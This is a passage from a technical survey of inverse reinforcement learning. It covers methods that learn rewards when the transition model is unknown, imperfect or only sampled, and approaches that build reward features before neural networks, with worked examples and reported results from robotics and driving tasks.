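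At the junction, the expert's beliefs come down to p, the probability of getting through the ice. Raising p raises the value of the short road at a rate of 10 − d and leaves the long road unchanged. If the expert takes the short road on k of n trips, the choice part of the gradient is

(10 − d) × (k − n π(short)).

The learner raises p if the expert uses the short road more often than predicted and lowers it if the expert uses it less often. The formula doesn't include outcomes, so the learner can put a limit on the safety of the ice without seeing a car drive on it. Suppose the learner knows that d = −100 and sees a thousand trips, all by the long road. An expert who believed that p was 0.99 would take the short road 71% of the time, so the learner can rule that value out. For any p above 0.93, the probability of seeing a thousand trips with none by the short road would be less than 5%.

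Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a grid made from a satellite image. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped to the left or right. In forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3, and otherwise the agent either stayed where it was or ended up in one of the other cells within reach, at random. The true reward was 6 times the brightness of the cell, plus 6 at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. The learner had to estimate two reward weights and 45 transition parameters, with five for each of the four moves on each terrain and five for staying put.

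Herman and colleagues mainly compared SERD with a two-step learner that estimated transitions by smoothed counting and then ran maximum causal entropy IRL. SERD gave a higher likelihood to new demonstrations and needed far fewer demonstrations to do well, and both its transition model and its policy were closer to the true ones. They then transferred the learned reward and transition model to a second satellite image, where the agent had to cross terrain in combinations it had rarely or never seen, and SERD again predicted the expert best.

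These tests suited the method because the simulated expert followed the softmax formula exactly and had true beliefs, and the learner had the right features and a correct map of the terrain. Predicting real people is harder, but Herman reports in the later thesis that SERD also improved predictions of human behaviour in a simulated hallway with pedestrians.

### The expert's beliefs and the real dynamics

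In the likelihood above, θ_A appears only in the choice term and θ_T only in the outcome term. The expert's choices are therefore evidence about what the expert believes, and they can fill gaps in the learner's estimate of the real transition model only if those beliefs are correct. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Herman and colleagues imposed it in their satellite-image experiments by setting θ_A equal to θ_T, so those experiments did not test whether SERD can distinguish the expert's beliefs from the real transition model.

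When the assumption is false, the learner mistakes the effects of the expert's errors for part of the reward. In the earlier example, the driver had d = 0 but overestimated the danger of the ice, so the learner inferred d = −10. If the learner then plans with this reward and the true p of 0.9, it values both roads at 8 and, like the driver, takes each half the time. A learner that recovered d = 0 would value the short road at 9 and do better than the driver. Herman and colleagues mention such improvements on the expert as future work.

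In general, however, behaviour does not determine both the reward and the beliefs. Rawat and Rust show this by counting parameters. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy consists of |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities, while the discount factor, the reward and the beliefs together have 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| parameters. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, the policy gives 3,000 observable numbers, but there are more than 4 million unknowns. At the junction, an expert who takes the short road 73% of the time could have any p and d that satisfy (1 − p)(10 − d) = 1.

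Outside knowledge of the reward can make it possible to infer an agent's beliefs about transitions from its behavior. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, where it is reasonable to assume a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. If researchers also place some restrictions on the form of a player's beliefs, they can infer from the direction of the player's serves how the player thinks direction affects the chance of winning.

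Transitions that share parameters can also help. Suppose the same driver faces a second junction, where the short road crosses two patches of the same ice and the long road is again worth 8. The driver gets through with probability p², so the short road is worth 10 − (1 − p²)(10 − d). Since (1 − p)(10 − d) = 1 from the first junction, this simplifies to 9 − p. The choices at the second junction therefore determine p, and the equation from the first junction then gives d. But the evidence is weak, because the driver takes the short road on 52.5% of trips if p is 0.9 and on 55% if p is 0.8. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 trips. SERD benefited from the same kind of sharing on the satellite image, where one set of probabilities covered every forest cell. If the two patches of ice differed, the calculation would still give values for p and d, but both would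 be wrong.

### How a policy exploits a learned model

Counting fails when a learner rarely sees the same state twice, as with a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. A neural network, often called a world model, can then replace the table of probabilities. It makes predictions even for states and actions unlike any in its training data, and some of these predictions are far too favourable. A policy trained inside the model earns a high predicted reward by exploiting these errors. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe agents in simulated mazes that "teleport through walls" in this way.

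A planner can exploit errors in a transition model even when the model is fitted well. Suppose a car gets through each of 20 icy shortcuts half the time, and the model is estimated from four recorded trips on each. There is a 72% chance that the car got through at least one shortcut on all four trips. The planner will then choose such a shortcut and expect certain success. The more shortcuts there are, the more likely it is that one looks much better than it is.

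In IRL, errors in the model also distort the learned reward. The learner runs its policy in the model to estimate how often the policy meets each feature, then compares the result with the expert's record. Here the policy takes the shortcut, which the model wrongly treats as perfect, while the expert, who knows about the ice, takes the long road. The update then raises the weight on the long road, as if the expert preferred it for its own sake. This is the same mistake as in the carpet example, but here the learner's own optimisation causes it.

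The usual protection is to penalise the policy for entering regions where the model is uncertain. MWAL's dead state is an extreme form of this. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that such pessimism limits how well an agent can generalise, and propose repairing the model instead. A person compares two imagined trajectories and picks the more physically realistic one, and training makes that trajectory more likely under the model. The comparisons focus on places where several separately trained models make different predictions. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons with simulated answers raised the share of correct transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. Training a model from scratch this way takes about a million comparisons to reach the accuracy that 1,000 recorded transitions provide. Bhamidipaty and colleagues developed the method for ordinary reinforcement learning and did not test it in IRL.

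### Penalties for uncertainty in a fixed dataset

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) brought the penalty into IRL in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, uses a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of transitions that need not come from the expert. It first trains several neural networks on the transitions, each predicting the next state with a margin of uncertainty. The penalty U(s,a) is the negative of the largest margin.

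The method then looks for the reward parameters θ that make the expert's actions most likely, on the assumption that the expert maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ; θ) + U(sₜ,aₜ) + entropy of the action choice)]

inside the learned model. The gradient has the familiar form. The learner adds up the derivative of the reward along an expert trajectory and subtracts the same sum along a trajectory that its policy generates in the model. It improves the policy by one step after each reward update instead of solving the whole planning problem again. Zeng and colleagues prove that this shortcut still converges, and that with a linear reward it finds the best solution to the approximate likelihood that it optimises.

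They also show that the effect of model error on the likelihood is at most proportional to the average error over the state-action pairs that the expert visits, so the transition data need to cover only those pairs. This bound concerns how well the method predicts the expert's actions, and a good prediction does not require a correct reward. The bound is therefore consistent with the earlier point that IRL depends on the outcomes of rejected actions.

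The penalty itself can distort the reward, because the method in effect assumes that the expert is wary of exactly those places that are missing from the learner's data. The careful driver, with d = −100, uses the short road once in 8,000 trips, which implies that this road is worth −1. If the learned model has the correct p of 0.9 but attaches a penalty of −10 to the short road for lack of data, the reward has to account for a value of only 9, because 9 − 10 = −1, and the learner infers d = 0. It then reproduces the driver's caution perfectly but treats the ditch as harmless. If someone later collected data on the ice and removed the penalty, an agent with this reward would take the short road 73% of the time.

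Zeng and colleagues tested Offline ML-IRL on three simulated robots, with 5,000 expert demonstrations for each. The additional transitions came from a partly trained policy ("medium"), from the whole training history of such a policy ("medium-replay"), or from a mixture of partly trained and expert behaviour ("medium-expert"). They compared it with *CLARE* (2023), another model-based method, which makes the learned reward itself conservative. They also compared it with behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, which imitate the expert without inferring a reward and used only the expert demonstrations. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the expert's. Cells with three numbers show results for the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data, in that order.

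| Robot | Offline ML-IRL | CLARE | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 70 / 87 / 95 | 86 / 82 / 95 | 80 | 88 |
| HalfCheetah | 63 / 76 / 92 | 7 / 4 / 5 | 37 | 9 |
| Walker2d | 74 / 74 / 78 | 4 / 5 / 18 | 43 | 59 |

Offline ML-IRL had the best score on all six datasets for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but a competitor was ahead, sometimes narrowly, on all three for Hopper. As the theory predicts, Offline ML-IRL did best with the medium-expert data, which cover the expert's behaviour most fully. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low scores of *CLARE* to its objective, which matches the visits in all the collected data combined. When expert demonstrations are a small part of the data, *CLARE* therefore mostly imitates the other policies. Zeng and colleagues ran *CLARE* themselves, so its scores also depend on how well they tuned it.

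Zeng and colleagues also tested the reward separately from the policy. They used the reward learned with the medium-expert data to score every transition in the medium-replay data, then trained a new policy on those scores. The new policy performed about as well as one learned directly. This is evidence that the reward carries over to new data, but the experiment didn't test it under different transition dynamics, since the robots and their physics stayed the same.

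### A world model trained on a real robot

A robot that can act is less vulnerable to errors in its model, because it can try a plan and see what happens. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) presents MPAIL2, a method based on this principle. The robot receives recordings of camera and other sensor readings from a task, but not the actions that produced them. It also receives no simulator, reward or pretrained networks.

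An encoder network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Both learn only from prediction errors on the robot's own experience. A reward network scores pairs of consecutive latent states. Training raises its scores for pairs from the demonstrations and lowers them for pairs from the robot's experience. To act, the robot samples many short sequences of actions, predicts their results, and favours those with the highest sum of learned reward and estimated later value. It executes the start of the resulting plan, records what happened, and plans again.

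This design limits exploitation in two ways. If the model's predictions make a plan look better than it is, the robot is likely to try it, and the disappointing result becomes training data for the model. The reward update also compares the demonstrations with transitions that occurred, whereas Offline ML-IRL compares them with transitions generated by its model. Model errors can still lead the robot to collect unhelpful data, but they don't directly enter the comparison used to learn the reward.

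Han and colleagues trained two robot arms from scratch on three tasks, with three independent runs for each. The table shows success rates in per cent. "Best" is the most successful saved version of the networks, which the researchers picked after testing, and "last" is the version at the end of training.

| Task | MPAIL2, best / last | Without the planner, best / last | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
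| Push a block | 100 / 62 | 64 / 34 | 94 |
| Pick up and place an object | 82 / 68 | 16 / 16 | 12 |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55 / 35 | 4 / 2 | 34 |

MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place an object in less than 40 minutes. Behaviour cloning had access to the demonstrated actions, but MPAIL2 did not. With the same amount of practice, neither a reinforcement learning method that received both rewards and actions nor a version of the IRL method without a world model ever succeeded. A user without test results would have to rely on the final trained version, and judged by that version, MPAIL2 clearly beats behaviour cloning only on the pick-and-place task.

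Reusing the networks also helped the robot learn related tasks. After learning to push a block one way, it reached its best performance at pushing the other way in 20 minutes instead of 50. For placing an object in a new direction, the best success rate rose from 53% to 94%. The last versions showed no such benefit. With the reused networks, the robot reached 47% for placing and 64% for pushing, compared with 43% and 80% when it started from scratch.

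Further tests support keeping the reward out of the encoder's training. When Han and colleagues also used the reward and value networks to train the encoder, the latent states collapsed in four of five runs, so the reward network could no longer distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour. Early in training, while the reward was still changing, the planner succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy network alone, but the policy network did better once the reward had settled. The predicted rewards also became less accurate further into the future, which limits how far ahead the robot can plan reliably.

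Correcting a model by experience is practical only where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. In these experiments, a person reset the objects after each attempt, and the confined workspace, rather than the method, kept the robots safe. At the icy junction, a learner using the same approach would have to drive into the ditch repeatedly to learn how slippery the road is.

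## How can a reward be learned by sampling, with no transition model?

IRL needs a transition model only to find out how a policy would behave. A learner that can act in its environment can find this out by trial and error instead, using model-free reinforcement learning. However, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) point out in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this usually takes many steps and that IRL has to repeat it each time the reward changes. They propose collecting one set of trajectories and reweighting it for each new reward.

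### The cost of reinforcement learning in the inner loop

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the problem with a tree of choices. At each step the agent goes left or right, and the expert always goes left. While the learned reward is wrong, it may put a bonus on any end point, and the agent has to search for the bonus. A tree with 20 steps has about a million end points, and the next reward update may move the bonus to a different one.

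*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, the number of interactions standard IRL needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can start from states in the expert's demonstrations, the number per reward update grows only polynomially. But errors can then grow with the square of the task length, so the practical version mixes these starts with ordinary ones. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's transitions to the learner's stored experience, so the learner does not have to discover the high-reward states by itself. Both methods reduce the work done in the inner loop but do not remove it.

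### How the transition probabilities cancel

Relative entropy IRL starts from a baseline policy b, which might choose actions at random. Let B(ζ) be the probability of trajectory ζ under this policy. The method looks for the distribution P over trajectories that stays as close as possible to B while approximately matching the expert's feature totals:

minimise Σ P(ζ) log [P(ζ)/B(ζ)]

subject to |Σ P(ζ) fᵢ(ζ) − f̃ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

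The method minimises the relative entropy between P and B, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. As before, f(ζ) is the feature total along a trajectory and f̃ is its average in the demonstrations. The tolerance εᵢ allows for chance variation in a small set of demonstrations and shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of their number.

Solving this with a multiplier θᵢ for each feature, as in maximum entropy IRL, gives log [P(ζ)/B(ζ)] = θ·f(ζ) + constant, and hence

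P(ζ) = B(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ).

The gradient for θᵢ is again the expert's average minus the model's, except that the tolerance pulls each weight towards zero:

f̃ᵢ − Σ P(ζ) fᵢ(ζ) − εᵢ × (sign of θᵢ).

The sum runs over all possible trajectories, and P(ζ) contains transition probabilities that the learner does not know. The learner therefore estimates the sum by importance sampling. It draws trajectories from a distribution it can sample, and weights each one by its target probability divided by its probability under the sampling distribution.

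Let D(ζ) be the probability of the starting state multiplied by all the transition probabilities along the trajectory. Let b(ζ) and π(ζ) be the products of the action probabilities under the baseline policy and under the policy that collects the samples. The baseline then produces ζ with probability D(ζ)b(ζ), and the sampling policy produces it with probability D(ζ)π(ζ). Leaving out the constant Z(θ), the weight is

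w(ζ) = D(ζ) b(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / [D(ζ) π(ζ)]

w(ζ) = [b(ζ)/π(ζ)] × exp(θ·f(ζ)).

D(ζ) has cancelled. What remains are the action probabilities of two policies that the learner chose itself, and the reward of a trajectory that it has observed. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes Z(θ) as well, so the estimate of the model's average is

Σ w(ζ) f(ζ) / Σ w(ζ),

with both sums taken over the sampled trajectories. As with the expert's demonstrations, the environment has already drawn the outcomes with the right probabilities.

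The feature totals do not depend on θ, so when the reward changes, the learner keeps the trajectories and recalculates the weights. The recorded trajectories are therefore as reusable as an estimated transition model.

### One gradient step, and how the weights collapse

Suppose there is one feature with current weight θ = 1, and the learner has sampled three trajectories with feature counts of 0, 1 and 2. If the sampling policy is also the baseline, the ratio b/π is 1 and each trajectory's weight is exp(θ × count). The first row of the table shows the result, and the second row repeats the calculation with counts ten times as large.

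| Feature counts | Weights | Shares of the total weight | Estimated model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1; 2.72; 7.39 | 9%; 24%; 67% | 1.58 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 1; 22,026; 485 million | 0%; 0.005%; 99.995% | 20.00 |

In the first case, an expert average of 1.8 gives a gradient of 1.8 − 1.58 = 0.22, ignoring the tolerance. A step of size 1 raises θ to 1.22. The learner reweights the same three trajectories, gets a new model average of 1.66, and raises θ again. The updates stop at θ ≈ 1.72, where the model average is 1.8. With a tolerance of 0.1, they would stop earlier, at θ ≈ 1.34.

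In the second case, one trajectory has almost all the weight, so the estimate is effectively based on a single sample. A fourth trajectory with a count of 21 would get 73% of the weight and move the estimate to 20.73. Rescaling the feature does not help, because the weights depend on the total reward θ·f(ζ), which stays the same if θ adjusts. This collapse is most severe when the expert does much better than the sampling policy, because the learner then has to give very large weights to the few samples that resemble expert behaviour.

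Samples that miss the best trajectories cause a worse error. If the expert averages 25 and no sampled trajectory has a count above 20, no value of θ can bring the estimated average up to 25, and the updates raise θ indefinitely unless the tolerance covers the difference. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) reports that this happened often in experiments with small batches of samples. Adding the demonstrations to the samples prevented it. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) also recommends adding them, to reduce the variance of the estimate. Doing so requires a guess at the probability with which the expert produces each demonstration.

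Long trajectories make collapse more likely because differences in reward, and differences between the baseline and the sampling policy, accumulate over the steps. If the baseline gives an action a probability of 0.6 and the sampling policy gives it 0.5, the ratio for one step is 1.2, but if the action is repeated for 50 steps, the ratios multiply to about 9,100.

Comparing shorter stretches of behaviour can limit the problem. Xu, Gao and Hsu, in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept importance sampling but applied it to the next K steps from each state along the way. On a simulated hopping robot with tasks of 1,000 steps, K = 20 gave a score of 3,072 and passed 3,000 in under a million steps of practice. K = 100 reached 3,083 but needed more than ten million. With K = 5 the robot learned quickly but stopped at about 1,100, because stretches that short leave out the later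 consequences of an action. The method also needs a simulator that can return to each of those states, and many real systems cannot.

### The racetrack, the grid and the ball in a cup

Boularias and colleagues compared relative entropy IRL with two other methods that work without a known transition model. One estimated the transitions from random trajectories and then ran maximum entropy IRL. The other used maximum margin planning, an IRL method that looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by a margin, with the model-free algorithm SARSA in its inner loop. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but it updates each value using the action the agent takes next instead of the best available one. They then used the true transition model to compute the best policy for each learned reward, so that the scores would measure the quality of the reward and not the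 difficulty of learning a policy from it.

The racetrack had 5,100 states, made up of positions and velocities, and five actions. Attempts to change speed worked 90% of the time at low speed but only 20% at high speed. The reward was 5 for finishing and −1 for leaving the track, and the learner's three features were finishing, leaving the track, and a constant. From 10 demonstrations, relative entropy IRL and the model-based method both learned rewards that led to nearly optimal driving. But the model-based method had considerable help. It was given the possible next states for every state and action, so it only had to estimate the chance of success. Every race also began on the same line, so a few trajectories covered the relevant states.

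The SARSA version did worse than both. It also needed more practice trajectories than the graph shows, because Boularias and colleagues counted only those for a single reward update, and the method needed a fresh set for each update. A simple program that copied the expert's action in the nearest recorded states also drove optimally, but only when it had 100 demonstrations.

The second test used a 50 × 50 grid in which moves succeeded 70% of the time. One corner had a reward of 1, and each other cell had a reward of 0 or −1, chosen at random. The agent could start anywhere. The model-based method failed to learn that the corner was valuable, and its policies earned an average reward of zero. Boularias and colleagues attribute this failure to an inaccurate estimated model, caused by the scattered starting points. Ten trajectories of 100 steps each can cover at most 1,000 of the 10,000 state-action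 pairs.

Relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the expert's from only 10 random trajectories. This is surprising because ten random walks will usually miss any given corner of a 2,500-cell grid. The runaway described above is a likely explanation. If the expert reaches the goal and none of the samples do, every update raises the goal's weight. The weight then has the right sign, which is enough to send an agent to the goal, but its size depends mostly on when the updates stop.

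The third test used a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human motions and used 10 successful ones as demonstrations. They altered the other seven slightly so that the ball missed, then used them as starting points for a local search that tried to maximise the learned reward. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the resulting motions caught the ball every time, while the SARSA version needed more samples. They left out the model-based method because no accurate model of the toy was available. They did use a simulator, though, so the learner did without a transition model only in the sense that it never needed explicit transition probabilities.

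### What else cancels

With a baseline that chooses actions at random, the formula for P is the 2008 maximum entropy model, which gives too much probability to trajectories with lucky outcomes. Relative entropy IRL therefore has the same fault. At the icy junction, suppose the learner samples each road half the time and the expert takes the short road on 73% of trips. The expert then has about 1.46 times as many safe arrivals and accidents on the short road as the random driver, because the ice is equally slippery for both. In the formula, the ratio P(ζ)/B(ζ) depends only on reward, so two outcomes with the same ratio must have the same reward. With plenty of data and no tolerance, the learned reward is exactly the same for the ditch as for the goal, and taking the long road lowers the reward by 1.

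This reward reproduces the 73%. But if p fell to 0.5, a softmax driver with this reward would still take the short road 73% of the time, while the real expert would take it on only 5% of trips. For this reason, Gleave and Toyer assume deterministic transitions when they derive sampling methods of this family. The racetrack and the grid had random transitions but no rare disasters, and the method still did well there, perhaps because an agent could recover from most failed moves, so its feature totals depended mainly on its choices.

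### Sampling near the demonstrations

Random trajectories are of little use to a robot arm with seven joints, since almost none of them look like purposeful movement. Path integral IRL, which Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) present in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, takes its samples from the neighbourhood of each demonstration instead. The robot adds noise to the demonstrated motion, records the features of the results, and looks for weights that make the demonstration as probable as possible within this small set:

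exp(θ·f(demonstration)) / [exp(θ·f(demonstration)) + Σ exp(θ·f(sample))].

The expert's demonstration only has to be locally optimal, meaning better than nearby alternatives. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, which selects features from a longer list. The resulting problem is convex, so any locally best set of weights is also the best overall. Kalakrishnan and colleagues used the method to learn which posture an arm should adopt when several put the hand in the same place, and to learn a cost for planning grasping movements. The method outperformed earlier algorithms on high-dimensional problems.

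The formula above has no b/π factor, so it treats the samples as if they were spread evenly over all trajectories, even though they cluster around the demonstration. Finn and colleagues tested leaving out such weights on a simulated point mass for which they knew the true distribution of trajectories. The learner recovered roughly the right average motion but greatly overestimated its variation.

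Nearby samples also contain few mistakes to learn from. In *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson used path integral IRL to learn how carefully a surgical probe should avoid different soft objects. If neither the demonstrations nor the samples touch an object, the method cannot determine how sensitive that object is. They therefore wrote an algorithm that chooses which probe insertions the expert should demonstrate.

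In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) re-tested a 2010 version of path integral IRL with 20 noisy samples around one demonstration. Righetti also co-wrote the 2013 paper. A point mass had to reach a target while avoiding one, four or five obstacles. The path integral solutions had between 3.6 and 12.5 times the true cost of the demonstration, and in the two harder layouts the point mass never reached the target. A simulated arm using the same method hardly moved. Mehrdad and colleagues attribute the failures to the method's inability to balance a feature that rewards progress to the goal against one that penalises movement away from a reference state.

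They also tested a method from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2011). It starts from the same kind of local samples, but after each reward update it adds the best trajectory under the current reward. This version reached the target in two of the three layouts and also succeeded with the arm. Mehrdad and colleagues' method drops the local samples and learns only from these added trajectories. Early in training, some of them went straight through the obstacles, which showed the learner what to avoid. The method succeeded in all three layouts and needed just 14 trajectories for the arm. The comparison suggests that updating the samples as the reward changes matters more than having many of them. However, both of the better methods generated their new trajectories with an optimal control solver, which used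 known equations of motion in these tests.

### A fixed sampler and a fixed list of features

Relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL both sample from a distribution that is fixed before the reward is learned. The ideal distribution would favour trajectories with high reward, so nobody can choose it well without knowing the reward. Finn and colleagues found that extra samples generally did not improve either method on their simulated tasks, because all the samples came from the same distribution. They instead adapted the sampling distribution while learning a cost function represented by a neural network.

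Both methods also need someone to supply the features. For the ball-in-a-cup task, Boularias and colleagues supplied 29, including positions, velocities, their squares, and the distance and angle between ball and cup. They gave each feature a separate weight in 10 overlapping periods of the motion, for a total of 290 weights. One feature indicated whether the ball was in the cup, which was also how they judged success, so the learner did not have to discover the goal, though it still had to work out how to weight the other features.

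## How were reward features constructed before neural networks took over?

Researchers chose the 29 features of the ball-in-a-cup task by listing what might matter. Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) chose features for table tennis the same way in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded matches with motion-capture cameras and used IRL to find out what a skilled player aims for. Of their roughly 20 features, nine describe which region of the table the ball lands in. Others give the ball's speed and angle, its distance from the table's edges and from the opponent's right hand, and whether it went against the opponent's direction of movement. One feature extends the ball's path beyond the bounce and measures how close it comes to the opponent's elbow, since a ball near the body is harder to return.

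### What a hand-written list costs

Writing such a list takes knowledge of the game and some trial and error. One feature marks a shot as a smash if the ball travels faster than 10 metres per second, a threshold that Muelling and colleagues set empirically. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) describes engineering good features as among the hardest and slowest parts of building a high-performance system in robotics.

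The learned reward also cannot depend on anything the list omits. Muelling and colleagues left out spin, which is hard to measure, and chose rackets that produced little of it, so no number of recorded matches could reveal a preference about spin. Other omissions are harder to notice. Muelling and colleagues compared the average reward of each player's shots with the expert's, setting aside the feature for winning the rally. Under all three IRL methods they tried, the average reward of a novice who lost 17 to 33 was closer to the expert's than that of a club player who lost 20 to 33. The club player's advantage may have come from something the features do not measure, although a difference in playing style could also explain the result.

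### A reward that no weights can express

Even a complete list of features can fail if the reward depends on a combination of them. For example, if a driver should use headlights at night but not in daylight, the reward is 1 when exactly one of the features "daylight" (x₁) and "headlights on" (x₂) holds.

| x₁ | x₂ | Reward | x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
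| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A linear reward θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ needs θ₁ = 1 to match the second row and θ₂ = 1 to match the third, so it gives 2 in the last row instead of 0. Adding a constant does not help, because the constant must be zero to match the first row. Adding x₁ AND x₂ as a third feature with a weight of −2 corrects the last row without changing the others.

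Without a feature for the conjunction of headlights and time of day, maximum entropy IRL can stop at a useless reward. If half of all trips take place at night and the expert uses headlights only at night, the expert has them on for half of all trips. A weight of zero on headlights produces a driver who turns them on at random with probability one half, day or night. The feature expectations match, so the gradient is zero. With the conjunction, the learner can detect the error, because the random driver uses headlights in daylight on a quarter of all trips and the expert never does.

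Adding every possible conjunction of base features is impractical. Each feature can appear in a conjunction, appear negated or be absent, so 31 features allow 3³¹ combinations, or about 600 trillion. Earlier methods had to search for the useful conjunctions, whereas a neural network can learn the combination it needs during training.

### New features from the planner's mistakes

*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) introduced MMPBoost, which looks for a new feature wherever the current reward leads the planner astray. It extends maximum margin planning and works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each round has four steps:

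1. Fit the weights of the current features.
2. Make everything off the expert's path slightly cheaper, then plan the cheapest path. This handicap forces the expert's path to win by a margin.
3. Train a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to distinguish the base features along the planned path (labelled +1) from those along the expert's path (labelled −1).
4. Apply the classifier to every cell of the map and add its output as a new feature.

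A positive weight on the new feature raises the cost of the mistaken path and lowers the cost of the expert's path. The classifier's inputs are base features rather than locations, so the correction also applies to similar terrain elsewhere.

In one test of MMPBoost, a person drew paths on overhead photographs. The base features were the brightness of each pixel, five blurred versions of the image and a constant. Linear maximum margin planning found no useful weighted sum of these, so it assigned nearly the same cost everywhere and planned straight lines. The first feature MMPBoost built was largely a road detector, and the paths MMPBoost planned matched the human ones well. In another experiment, MMPBoost learned from 301 examples of an operator driving a robot vehicle off-road. After a few rounds, it agreed with the operator better than a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks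 of field testing, although it started from the engineers' own features.

Many planners require positive costs, and MMPBoost enforced this with a slow additional calculation in every round. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell's successor, LEARCH, adds each new function h to the logarithm of the cost instead:

cost ← cost × exp(α h).

Here α is the step size, and h is close to +1 for ground like that on the planned path and close to −1 for ground like that on the expert's path. With α = 0.5, one round raises the cost of the first kind of ground by about 65% and lowers the cost of the second by about 39%. Ten increases in a row multiply a cost by about 150, so LEARCH can quickly learn that some ground is far worse than the rest. Ratliff and colleagues report hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving through natural terrain using costs learned this way. *Applied Imitation Learning for Autonomous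 Navigation in Complex Natural Terrain* (Silver, 2009) describes how the approach also reduced designers' work on the Crusher vehicle.

### Logical combinations of base features

A classifier that compares two paths may pick up irrelevant features that differ between them. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, which both selects and combines features. FIRL alternates between two steps. It first assigns each state a reward so that the expert's actions are optimal and the rewards stay as close as possible to what the current features can express. It then fits a regression tree to these rewards. Each split tests one base feature, so each leaf is a conjunction, such as "fast AND close to a police car". The leaves become the features for the next round, and FIRL splits a leaf further if the rewards within it vary too much.

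Levine and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. The table gives their results for an expert who obeys the traffic rules.

| Method | Wrong predictions | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| MMPBoost, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
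| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |

Boosting did not improve on the linear method. Starting MMPBoost from a feature known to be relevant corrected the car's average speed, but the car still sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the expert never did. Levine and colleagues suggest that FIRL did better because it uses the whole state space to adjust the reward, while MMPBoost's classifiers use only two paths. They ran and tuned MMPBoost themselves, on a problem with the kind of distractors that FIRL was designed to handle.

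FIRL assumes that the expert never errs, so it may build features to justify mistakes. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for errors and replace the tree with a probability distribution that favours short lists of conjunctions. This distribution, the Indian buffet process, takes its name from diners choosing dishes. The base features are the diners and the conjunctions are the dishes. The first base feature joins α conjunctions on average. The m-th joins an existing conjunction with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier base features in it, and starts α/m new ones on average. For M base features, the expected number of conjunctions is therefore

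α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).

With α = 1 and 31 base features, this is about 4, but the number can rise or fall with the data. The learner repeatedly proposes small changes to the conjunctions and their weights, and tends to keep those that explain the demonstrations better. To judge each proposal, it still needs an inner loop that computes the optimal action values for the changed reward.

In Objectworld, Choi and Kim set the true reward to 1 in cells that were within 3 cells of an object of colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object of colour 2, to −2 where only the first condition held, and to 0 elsewhere. Their method found four features, while FIRL produced 21. Two of the four exactly matched the conjunctions that defined the true reward. The other two involved an irrelevant third colour and made the learned penalty about 70% larger near objects of that colour. When the expert acted at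 random a fifth of the time, the method outperformed FIRL.

Choi and Kim also predicted 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, on a network of 20,531 road segments.

| Method | Correct turns | Correct share of route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, base features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, base features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian IRL, constructed features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

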